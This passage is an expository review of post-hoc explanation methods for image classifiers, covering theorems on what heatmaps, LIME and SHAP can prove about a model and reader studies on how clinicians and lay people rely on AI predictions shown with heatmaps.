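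Some of these heatmaps may still be faithful. The AUC of networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test photos had one, so the watermark affected their output. A network trained on the half-and-half version may have learned to compensate for the watermark, which would also require responding to it. Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which removed any difference in sign. But a user who wants to find shortcuts needs to know whether the network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", and these heatmaps hardly helped with that.

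Frequent false alarms can make a heatmap weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose one model in ten relies on a watermark, and heatmaps highlight the watermark for 90% of those models and 70% of the others. A highlighted watermark then raises the probability that the model relies on it from 10% to only 12.5%.

Clark and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier successes, including the horse photos. The conclusion about those photos is safe because cutting and pasting the tag changed the predictions. The deep network's heatmaps for the same kind of photo also marked the horse and rider, so the tag didn't attract attribution just by standing out. But the heatmap alone was weaker evidence than it appeared at the time.

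### Why a clean heatmap is weak evidence

When a heatmap marks a hospital tag, the user can test whether the tag matters by removing it, adding it to other images and seeing what happens to the predictions. The test takes some time, but it will show whether the heatmap raised a false alarm. A heatmap that marks nothing suspicious doesn't suggest any test, and a model with a shortcut can produce such a heatmap in several ways.

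A shortcut may be absent from the image being explained, so methods that analyse only that image cannot show it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network that relied on a red patch misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. The paper identified the training images that had most influenced the prediction and marked the important pixels in them, which revealed the patch.

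An explanation may sometimes reveal a shortcut with a fixed position even when the shortcut is absent from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) includes a small demonstration with a network that had learned to associate a white square in the corner with "automobile". On images without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was still in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler saliency map. An alert user might wonder why an empty corner mattered. But users can't count on this effect, because Clark and colleagues found no raised attribution in the watermark's usual place when it was missing.

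The shortcut may also be a property of the image, such as contrast, rather than a region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a widely available data set. If a network relies on the contrast of the lungs, a faithful heatmap marks the lungs, just as it would for a network that had learned to recognise the disease. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) gives sensitivity to geometric transformations as another example of what attribution methods can miss.

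Finally, the user may see the shortcut marked and mistake it for good evidence. One of the patches that LIME marked in van Busschbach's photo of a wolf was its brown leg, which looks like a sensible reason to predict "wolf". He checked the training photos and found that most of the wolves had some brown fur in about the same place. The classifier had probably learned to expect a brown spot there, whether or not it belonged to a wolf.

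## What a local explanation can prove about a model

The tests with planted shortcuts measured how well particular methods worked on particular networks, and a better method might have done better. Several theorems address the more general question of what a perfectly computed explanation of one prediction would establish about the model. The convergence result for LIME doesn't answer this question, since it only identifies the numbers that LIME's weights approach. The answer depends heavily on what the user already knows about the model.

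### Explanations that rule out other models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) starts from the class F of all models that a user considers possible. A user who learns the score for one input x₀ can rule out every model that gives x₀ a different score. The explanation then rules out every model that would have received a different explanation at x₀. The explanation is informative if the remaining models form a less complex class than the models that fit the prediction alone.

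They measure complexity by how well the best model in a class can match random labels, a quantity called Rademacher complexity:

R_n(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i g(x_i) ]

Here x_1 to x_n are randomly drawn inputs and each label σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can match every possible set of labels has complexity 1, and a class with a single model has complexity 0. A class of two models, one that always outputs +1 and one that always outputs −1, has complexity 0.5 on two inputs.

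The definition uses complexity because an explanation can rule out a few odd models without giving the user any useful information. For example, a decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at x₀ rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at x₀, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before.

An explanation can also be faithful without being informative. One that only repeats the model's score is perfectly faithful but rules out no model. An edge detector's picture rules out none either, because it would be the same for every model.

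### A gradient fixed at one point

Suppose a model's "wolf" score depends only on the brightness of the snow. At a brightness of 0.8, the score is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4. If the model is linear, these two numbers determine the score at every brightness. If it can be any differentiable function, the gradient describes the score only very close to 0.8. The slope could be 0.4 between 0.7999 and 0.8001 and then change sharply, so that the score is 0 at 0.81.

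Günther and colleagues prove this. They take any model g that gives x₀ the right score and draw a ball around x₀ small enough to contain none of the n random inputs. They replace g with the true model f near the centre of the ball and join the two smoothly further out. The new model has f's gradient at x₀ but still gives g's outputs on all n inputs. The models that remain once the gradient is known can therefore match random labels as well as before, so the gradient is uninformative over the class of all differentiable functions. The same holds for polynomials of any degree, and for models that follow a straight line overall but have tiny, steep ripples.

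The argument extends to LIME. With fixed superpixels and a fixed replacement value, LIME's weights depend only on the scores of finitely many altered copies, at most 2^d for d superpixels, so one can repeat the construction with a tiny ball around each copy. If the model can be any differentiable function, LIME's weights are uninformative even when computed from every possible copy.

### SHAP values

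SHAP uses the model's behaviour over much larger parts of the input space. In the most widely used version, hidden features take their values from other examples, so the model scores mixtures, such as a loan applicant's own age combined with someone else's income. But the SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀.

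A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each of the n random inputs in its own tiny box that contains no such mixture. It can then match any labels and still have the required SHAP values. Günther and colleagues conclude that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

The same result holds for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature. This is more surprising because SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models, relative to its average. Even if SHAP correctly shows that an age of 41 adds 0.2 to an applicant's score, the tree for age could still add or subtract almost any amount at 42.

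### Conditions that restore information

Gradients become informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly. A bound on their size alone is not enough. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the score at distance r from x₀ lies within βr²/2 of the straight-line prediction. In the snow example with β = 4, the score at a brightness of 0.9 must lie between 0.52 and 0.56. At 0.3 it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. With β = 400, even the score at 0.9 could take any value.

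SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth, given enough random inputs. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves. If matching the random labels takes all eight, there is little room left to adjust the tree's average output. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the score for x₀ and that average, so they reveal the average and can rule the tree out.

An explanation can also carry a guarantee about a whole neighbourhood. A gradient is informative for any differentiable model with bounded gradients if the provider guarantees that it changes slowly within a stated radius of x₀. Similar results hold for two other types of explanation:

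| Explanation | Informative for trees of any depth? |
|---|---|
| A rule that fits x₀, when most but not all inputs that satisfy it get the same label | No |
| The same kind of rule with no exceptions | Yes |
| Some input with a different label | No |
| The nearest input with a different label | Yes |

The nearest input with a different label is informative because every input closer to x₀ must have the same label as x₀. Practical software usually searches for a nearby input with a different label without proving that it is the nearest. Formal explanation methods are designed to prove such statements about a network.

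Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide neighbourhood guarantees for heatmaps. They compute heatmaps for many noisy copies of a photo and record which pixels fall in the top K% of each. They certify a pixel as important if it is in the top K% for more than a share τ of the noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside for more than that share. This status then stays the same, with high confidence, under any change to the photo smaller than

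R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, for example, R is about 0.17. If a change affected all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photo equally, each could move by only about 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Anani and colleagues applied the method to 12 kinds of heatmap on five ImageNet networks. Their certificate covers the smoothed heatmap, not the original one, and it doesn't show that the prediction is correct. Stability alone also doesn't make a heatmap informative, because one that always marked the centre of the photo would get a certificate for every pixel.

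### Attributions that do no better than guessing

Users often ask narrower questions, such as whether the "wolf" score would change if the snow were slightly darker. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common properties of attribution methods can make such questions unanswerable. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score for the photo and the average score for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

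With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution. Suppose the snow has a brightness of 0.8 in the photo and 0 in the baseline. If two models both score the photo 0.7 and the baseline 0.2, the snow's attribution is 0.5 for both, even if one model's score is flat between brightnesses of 0.7 and 0.9 while the other's rises steeply there. Two models that behave identically near a brightness of 0.8 get different attributions if they score the baseline differently.

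The theorem covers any rule for deciding from an attribution whether a model behaves in one way or another near the input. If the question is whether the snow matters locally, sensitivity is the chance that the rule detects an effect that exists, and specificity is the chance that it reports no effect when there is none. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" achieves 1 + 0. Both quantities are for the worst model in the class, so the theorem does not mean that every attribution is as bad as a guess.

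The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine either local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs, are rich enough. A user can answer the question with the plain gradient if the change is small enough, because the gradient doesn't depend on a baseline.

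The problem also occurs outside worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues considered models of the form axⁿ − x, with n ≥ 2 and a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope in between 25% and 50% of cases.

They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets, and used attributions to judge whether a feature affected the output and in which direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

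The image result is weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. The features were single pixels, not superpixels, and this version of LIME added random noise to the image and used only 100 samples. The smallest images had 784 pixels, far too many to estimate each pixel's effect reliably from 100 samples. A test on superpixels with enough samples could give a different result.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the score changes by at most L per unit of change in a feature. A user wants to know whether a change of up to δ can move the score by at least ε, and tries n random changes. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

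1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a sensitivity of 92% for one feature. For ten features that can change together, such as the pixels of a small watermark, a sensitivity above 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Few users also know a useful value of L for a deep network. Testing one specified change, such as painting grass over the snow, takes one additional run.

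### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, fit a simple model to the original model near the input. They differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation don't work this way.

The "no free lunch" theorem for local explanations applies when no model simple enough to serve as an explanation can match the original model on every input. Each simple model has a largest error across all inputs. Let D be the smallest such error that any simple model achieves. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least D. The proof finds an input where the explanation's error is at least D and builds a neighbourhood that includes it.

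For example, take the function x² between −1 and 1, with straight lines as the simple models. The best line is the constant ½, whose largest error is 0.5, so D = 0.5. The tangent at x = 0.5 is accurate to within 0.01 between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, but off by 2.25 at x = −1.

The theorem assumes very little about the simple models or the measure of error, but it is fairly weak. The bad neighbourhood may be one that no user cares about, and if the original model is linear, D is zero and the result is trivial. In practice, the theorem means that "the best explanation" is undefined until someone specifies a neighbourhood.

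### How much data an auditor needs

A developer can check an explanation by running the model on more inputs, but an outsider often can't. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs, the model's labels and the explanations. A group of job applicants who pooled the decisions and explanations they had received would be in this position. Each explanation is a region around the input and a simple classifier that should imitate the model there. The auditor can check whether the classifier from one applicant's explanation matches the model's decisions for other applicants in its region.

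This works only if the region contains other applicants. Let λ be the smallest probability that a random input falls in an explanation's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, for any auditor, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor needs roughly 1/λ inputs. With fewer, the auditor has at least a one-in-three chance of misjudging the share of bad explanations, meaning those that are wrong on more than a chosen share γ of their region. They also describe an auditing procedure that needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors, no more than

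1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

inputs, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the tolerated errors. With λ = 0.01 and the other three values at 0.1, this is about a million.

The theorems assume two labels and independently drawn inputs, and the lower bound also requires strict tolerances and a feature that varies continuously. The theorems don't cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region.

The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label. If the region is a ball, any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either mislabels at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all data. With 20 features, that limit is less than one input in a billion.

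Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions are also extremely small for images, though they don't measure them. This seems right for LIME, because its altered copies all come from one photo, and no other photo in a test set would resemble them. The two researchers conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful audit would show only that the simple classifiers imitate the model, which the researchers consider necessary but not sufficient for trusting the explanations.

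*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. Researchers have built models whose explanations look harmless, so an explanation proves less when it comes from an interested party.

Cryptography can solve part of this problem. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank commits to a fixed model and attaches a proof to each explanation. A customer can then verify that the bank ran LIME as declared on that model, without seeing the model's weights. For fully connected networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. The proof verifies the calculation but does not make LIME's weights any more informative.

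### How far the theorems apply to trained networks

A common reply is that these theorems concern broad classes of models, while training may produce networks that behave much better than the worst member of the class. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their theory doesn't exclude this. Günther and colleagues point out that some accurate image classifiers have low curvature, but leave open how low it must be for an explanation to be useful in practice.

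A gradient can tightly bound the model's output on a different photo only if the curvature is very low. Two 224 × 224 photos that differ by 0.1 in every colour value are about 39 units apart, so the margin βr²/2 is roughly 750β. To keep it below 0.1, β would have to be less than about 0.00013. A much larger β would be acceptable for smaller changes, such as slightly darkening one patch.

Günther and colleagues developed their results with tabular data in mind. The mathematics also covers images, but they leave the implications to future work. One of their examples suggests that images may not be easier. It uses models that are constant on each cell of a known grid. SHAP is informative about these models when the data fill the whole square, but can be uninformative when all the data lie on its diagonal. The inputs SHAP creates by mixing data points then fall mostly off the diagonal, where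 the model can change without affecting its predictions on real data. Photographs similarly occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and copies with grey patches lie outside that part.

Another objection is that a local explanation is only meant to describe one decision, so it need not reveal anything about other inputs. Günther and colleagues answer that practical methods already examine the model's behaviour away from x₀, and that judging a method requires comparing its explanations across inputs. The objection is still partly right, because a LIME weight can correctly describe a patch's average effect on altered copies of one photo. But treating that weight as evidence about the next photo requires an assumption about the model that the explanation doesn't supply.

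Explanations may be more useful when someone tests what they suggest. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drug discovery, where an explanation can point to a region of a genetic sequence and a physical experiment can then check whether the region matters. The theorems don't count against this use, because the experiment provides the evidence even if the explanation that prompted it was uninformative.

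## What people conclude from heatmaps

A doctor who gets a prediction and a heatmap usually can't run an experiment to test the explanation, and has to decide from the two whether to believe the prediction. Even a heatmap that proves little about the model could help if heatmaps of wrong predictions tend to look different from heatmaps of right ones. Researchers have tested whether heatmaps help by giving people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with and without heatmaps.

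### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a model appropriately when they accept its right predictions and reject its wrong ones. (Reliance here is a person's dependence on a model, not a model's dependence on part of an image.) Overreliance means accepting wrong predictions, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. If a model is right in a share p of cases, and a person accepts a share a of its right predictions and a share b of its wrong ones, the share of correct decisions is

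p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right.

| User | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| With heatmaps | 74 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 80 |
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |

The heatmaps raise the user's accuracy from 72% to 80%, but the user accepts 14 of the model's errors instead of 8, and would do equally well by accepting every prediction. The gain also depends on how often the model is right. If the model were right only half the time and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the heatmaps would lower the user's accuracy from 67.5% to 61.3%. Researchers therefore have to report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

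### A biased model for chest X-rays

In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. The participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They assessed two patients without AI, then three with predictions from a sound model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

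Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps might therefore have offset much of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they are unlikely to have offset all of it.

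University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bones, whose density changes with age. This could have warned clinicians about the model, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The students in the husky experiment noticed the snow much more readily, perhaps because a snowy background is easier to interpret than a highlighted collarbone.

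### Telling right labels from wrong ones

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a classifier's labels were correct. Everyone saw the photo, the label and the classifier's confidence score. Some also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. Others saw the three most similar training photos with the predicted label. As a control, another group saw a heatmap from an object detector that marked the most prominent object without using the classifier.

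A third of the images in the pool had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third had errors the researchers had caused by slightly changing the pixels. The table shows the users' average accuracy on everyday photos from ImageNet and on photos of 120 dog breeds.

| Shown in addition to the score | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
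| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on ImageNet, and it was not statistically significantly better than the object detector. Any information about the classifier from the Grad-CAM heatmaps was of little use for this task. On dogs, all the groups scored below the roughly 67% that someone would have scored by rejecting every label.

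The heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the manipulated images and weighted the rest to match the original data. On ImageNet, people with only the confidence score reached 84.8% accuracy, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.8%. A simple rule that accepted every label with a confidence score of at least 0.55 reached 80.8%. Most labels in this mixture are right, so part of the benefit could come from users accepting more of them. On dogs, a similar rule reached 81.1%. People did worse than that with confidence scores alone and with heatmaps, and did better only with the similar photos, reaching 82.9%.

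Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the class names in *HIVE* so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They recruited 50 participants for each study, and several studies used Grad-CAM heatmaps for a bird species classifier. Participants who saw one heatmap at a time believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. With equal numbers of each, 52.6% of their decisions would be right, barely better than chance.

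These figures don't show that heatmaps caused the participants to believe wrong predictions. There was no group without explanations, because the names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. The participants may simply have tended to say yes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which people use very differently.

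A second task in *HIVE* avoids both problems. Participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and chose the one they thought was correct, so a general tendency to say yes could not affect the result. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Kim and colleagues also asked which species the classifier had predicted, and participants identified it 53.6% of the time even when the classifier was wrong. The heatmaps seem to have helped people recognise the classifier's prediction, which is useful for finding the right species only when that prediction is right.

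### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments involve larger groups and more medical professionals. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photos, with and without AI, and the AI classified ten correctly. Average accuracy without AI was 69.7%. The table shows the change in percentage points with each kind of help.

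| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same with Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same with similar photos | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same with text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The kinds of help that raised average accuracy most also did the most harm when the AI was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so a 15.3-point fall in accuracy on photos the AI got wrong means that 15.3 points more of the answers repeated its mistake. The prediction alone accounted for most of the gain and most of the harm, and adding the heatmap changed little. Text was more persuasive. If its effects stayed the same, people would do worse with text than with the prediction alone when the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

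Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. Wrong AI predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to expertise. But without AI, the doctors named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters, because more of the students followed the AI whether or not it was right.

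It is safer to conclude that the explanations brought the doctors no demonstrated benefit in accuracy than that the bare prediction helped them most. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) presents the second claim as a main finding of the published version, but in the preprint the largest gap, 8.1 points between the bare prediction and text, was not statistically significant.

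*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a SmoothGrad heatmap accompanied the prediction. The increase from adding the heatmap was not significant. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw explanations from LIME, explanations from LRP, or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change to get a different label. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, higher trust is not an advantage in itself if it extends to wrong predictions.

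### The brain-scan trial

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) summarised a trial from The Lancet Digital Health with a more favourable result. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. In separate sessions, they read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and visual annotations. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who was right 80% of the time without AI would then be right about 88% of the time.

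This figure combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction and leaves out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The abstract of the earlier preprint, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), reports a more direct comparison, in which annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved performance, especially on difficult scans with bleeding. The abstract includes no claim that annotations reduced overreliance.

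It is also unclear whether the trial tested post-hoc explanations. Gaube and colleagues refer to "annotations" and Yesil to annotated overlays, but neither identifies them as heatmaps computed from a trained model. They could also be marks drawn by a person or the output of a network trained to locate bleeding. The trial supports showing clinicians where a suspected bleed is, but it can't count as evidence for LIME or Grad-CAM.

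The conclusion that underreliance did more harm than overreliance depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI makes 40 right predictions and 10 wrong ones, rejecting 10% of the right ones loses as many correct diagnoses as accepting 40% of the wrong ones. Still, underreliance seems to be common in medicine. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with over 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. Participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. AI advice raised average accuracy by only 2 points, appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice.

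Another head CT study shows that greater acceptance can bring more false alarms. Novak (2026) describes a commercial tool that lists suspected abnormalities and marks their location on the scan. Thirty clinicians read 150 scans without the tool and, after a break, with it. The share of critical abnormalities they found rose from 82.8% to 89.7%, but the share of normal scans they recognised as normal fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 had an abnormality, those rates would mean about 7 more detections and 50 more false alarms. Many hospitals might accept that exchange. Since no group used the tool without the marks, the study doesn't show how much the marks contributed to either change.

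### Why a heatmap can persuade

Kim and colleagues attribute their results to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. A doctor who has just read "pneumonia" may look for a reason to agree and find one in a bright patch on the X-ray. The dog experiment is better evidence for this than *HIVE*, because it included people who saw no explanation. On photos the researchers had manipulated, people shown heatmaps or similar photos tended to agree with wrong labels more often than people shown only the confidence score.

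If confirmation is the problem, making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's should help. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. When people saw the AI's answer first, the share of lay people who were right only when the AI was right increased by an average of 8.4 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with text explanations. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the benefit of answering first is plausible but not well established.

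People may also take a heatmap as a sign that the model is competent. In the skin study, doctors' confidence rose significantly with Grad-CAM or text but not with similar photos or the prediction alone. Participants in *HIVE* would prefer a model without explanations to one with them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 points more accurate. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations combining text with marked regions increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system.

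These results concern confidence and preference, which don't necessarily lead people to accept more errors. Some heatmaps even reduce trust. In the 200-user study of dog-breed classifiers, SmoothGrad made people who had received no warning less willing to recommend a flawed model. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, users who saw the object detector's heatmaps rejected more labels than the other groups. A heatmap's effect on trust therefore depends on what it marks, and users may well misread the heatmap.

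A heatmap also shows a location but not which feature there the model used. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong, and that on dogs they marked a large part of the body without singling out the feature that distinguishes the breed. A bright patch over a dog's chest fits either a Gordon setter or a mountain dog. The heatmaps of the biased X-ray model marked bones, but the clinicians had to work out that the model was using bone density to estimate age.

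### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make a prediction easy to check. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations helped people resist wrong advice if the explanations were simpler than the task, but not if they were as hard to understand as the task was to solve. Paying people for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the expected gain.

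This fits the results for similar photos. One classifier labelled a bee-eater a "lorikeet". Lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern, so three photos of them let a user see the mistake without knowing either bird species. On the manipulated dog photos, the same kind of explanation misled users because the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and a lay person could not tell them apart.

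Small abnormalities in medical scans are also a promising case, because a radiologist may overlook a small lung lesion while searching a whole X-ray but recognise it at once after looking in the right place. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports that explanations helped radiologists who searched 50 chest X-rays for lesions. Only 7 of the X-rays contained any, so someone who always answered "no lesion" would have been right 86% of the time. The number of lesions found is therefore more informative than overall accuracy. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) also reports a benefit from explanations, which were designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning.

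This kind of help requires the heatmap to mark the right place, and common heatmap methods locate disease on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists do. It also helps more with false alarms than with misses. If a model reports a bleed and marks a spot, a radiologist can examine the spot and reject the report. If the model wrongly reports that a scan is normal, the heatmap may not mark anything near the bleed, and the radiologist still has to search the whole scan.

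## Why a faithful explanation does not validate a prediction

A heatmap can mislead a doctor by misrepresenting the model. A better explanation method might fix that, but even a perfectly accurate heatmap would not show that the model's prediction is correct. Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a mole "melanoma", and the heatmap correctly shows that the label was based only on the mole. To treat this as a reason to believe that the patient has melanoma, a doctor would need premises that the heatmap does not contain.

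### The missing premises

To get from "the model based this label on the mole" to "this label is right", the doctor has to assume that:

1. the mole is a legitimate basis for the label;
2. the model reads the mole correctly;
3. both of these hold for patients and photos like the present one.

The first premise is a fact about skin cancer, the second is about how the model uses the region, and the third is about the patients it is used on. Even if all three are true, the label is only probable, because some harmless moles look very much like melanomas. To find out how probable, someone has to count how many of the model's labels are right and how many are wrong.

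The first premise is often false. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, skin markings and pen annotations among the features that correlate with disease labels in training data but have no bearing on the disease. If doctors tend to mark suspicious moles with a pen before photographing them, a classifier can learn to associate ink with melanoma. It will then label a marked melanoma correctly, but because of the ink rather than the mole.

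Bad reasons can even go with better results. Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 moles "melanoma", and biopsies later show which labels were right:

| Faithful heatmap marks | Labels | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mole | 600 | 420 | 70% |
| The ink | 400 | 360 | 90% |

This could happen in a clinic where doctors use the pen only when they are fairly sure. A colleague who accepted every label based on the mole and rejected every label based on ink would be right in 460 cases, compared with 780 if they had accepted all the labels.

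The 70% and 90% figures come from the biopsies and could not be read off the heatmaps. Once such figures are available, a heatmap may help sort reliable predictions from unreliable ones, but the validation still comes from checking predictions against biopsies. The figures also apply only to that clinic. In a clinic where nurses put ink on every mole, a label based on ink would be uninformative.

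### The right region, read wrongly

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photo of a Siberian husky with two nearly identical heatmaps, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". If the network had called the dog a flute, which Rudin does not report, the heatmap for the wrong label would have looked as sensible as the one for the right label. She concludes that a user who knows which part of an image the network uses still does not know how the network uses it. She also criticises the habit of publishing heatmaps only for the correct class, which hides the problem.

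Those two heatmaps may have been unfaithful, but the problem would remain even if they were perfectly faithful. Swapping the output names of any classifier with two classes, "husky" and "wolf", changes none of its calculations, so a faithful heatmap for the winning class stays the same on every photo. But the swapped classifier is right exactly where the original is wrong. A few dozen labelled photos would be enough to identify the worse one. Heatmaps would reveal it only to someone who could already tell a husky from a wolf, and who could therefore check the predictions without them.

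Something similar can happen in medicine. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* includes heatmaps from a network that examines CT scans of the lungs. The heatmaps marked nodules and ground-glass opacities (hazy patches) in patients with COVID-19 and in patients with other types of pneumonia. These abnormalities are reasonable places to look for either diagnosis, so the marked region would do little to help a doctor tell which disease a patient had.

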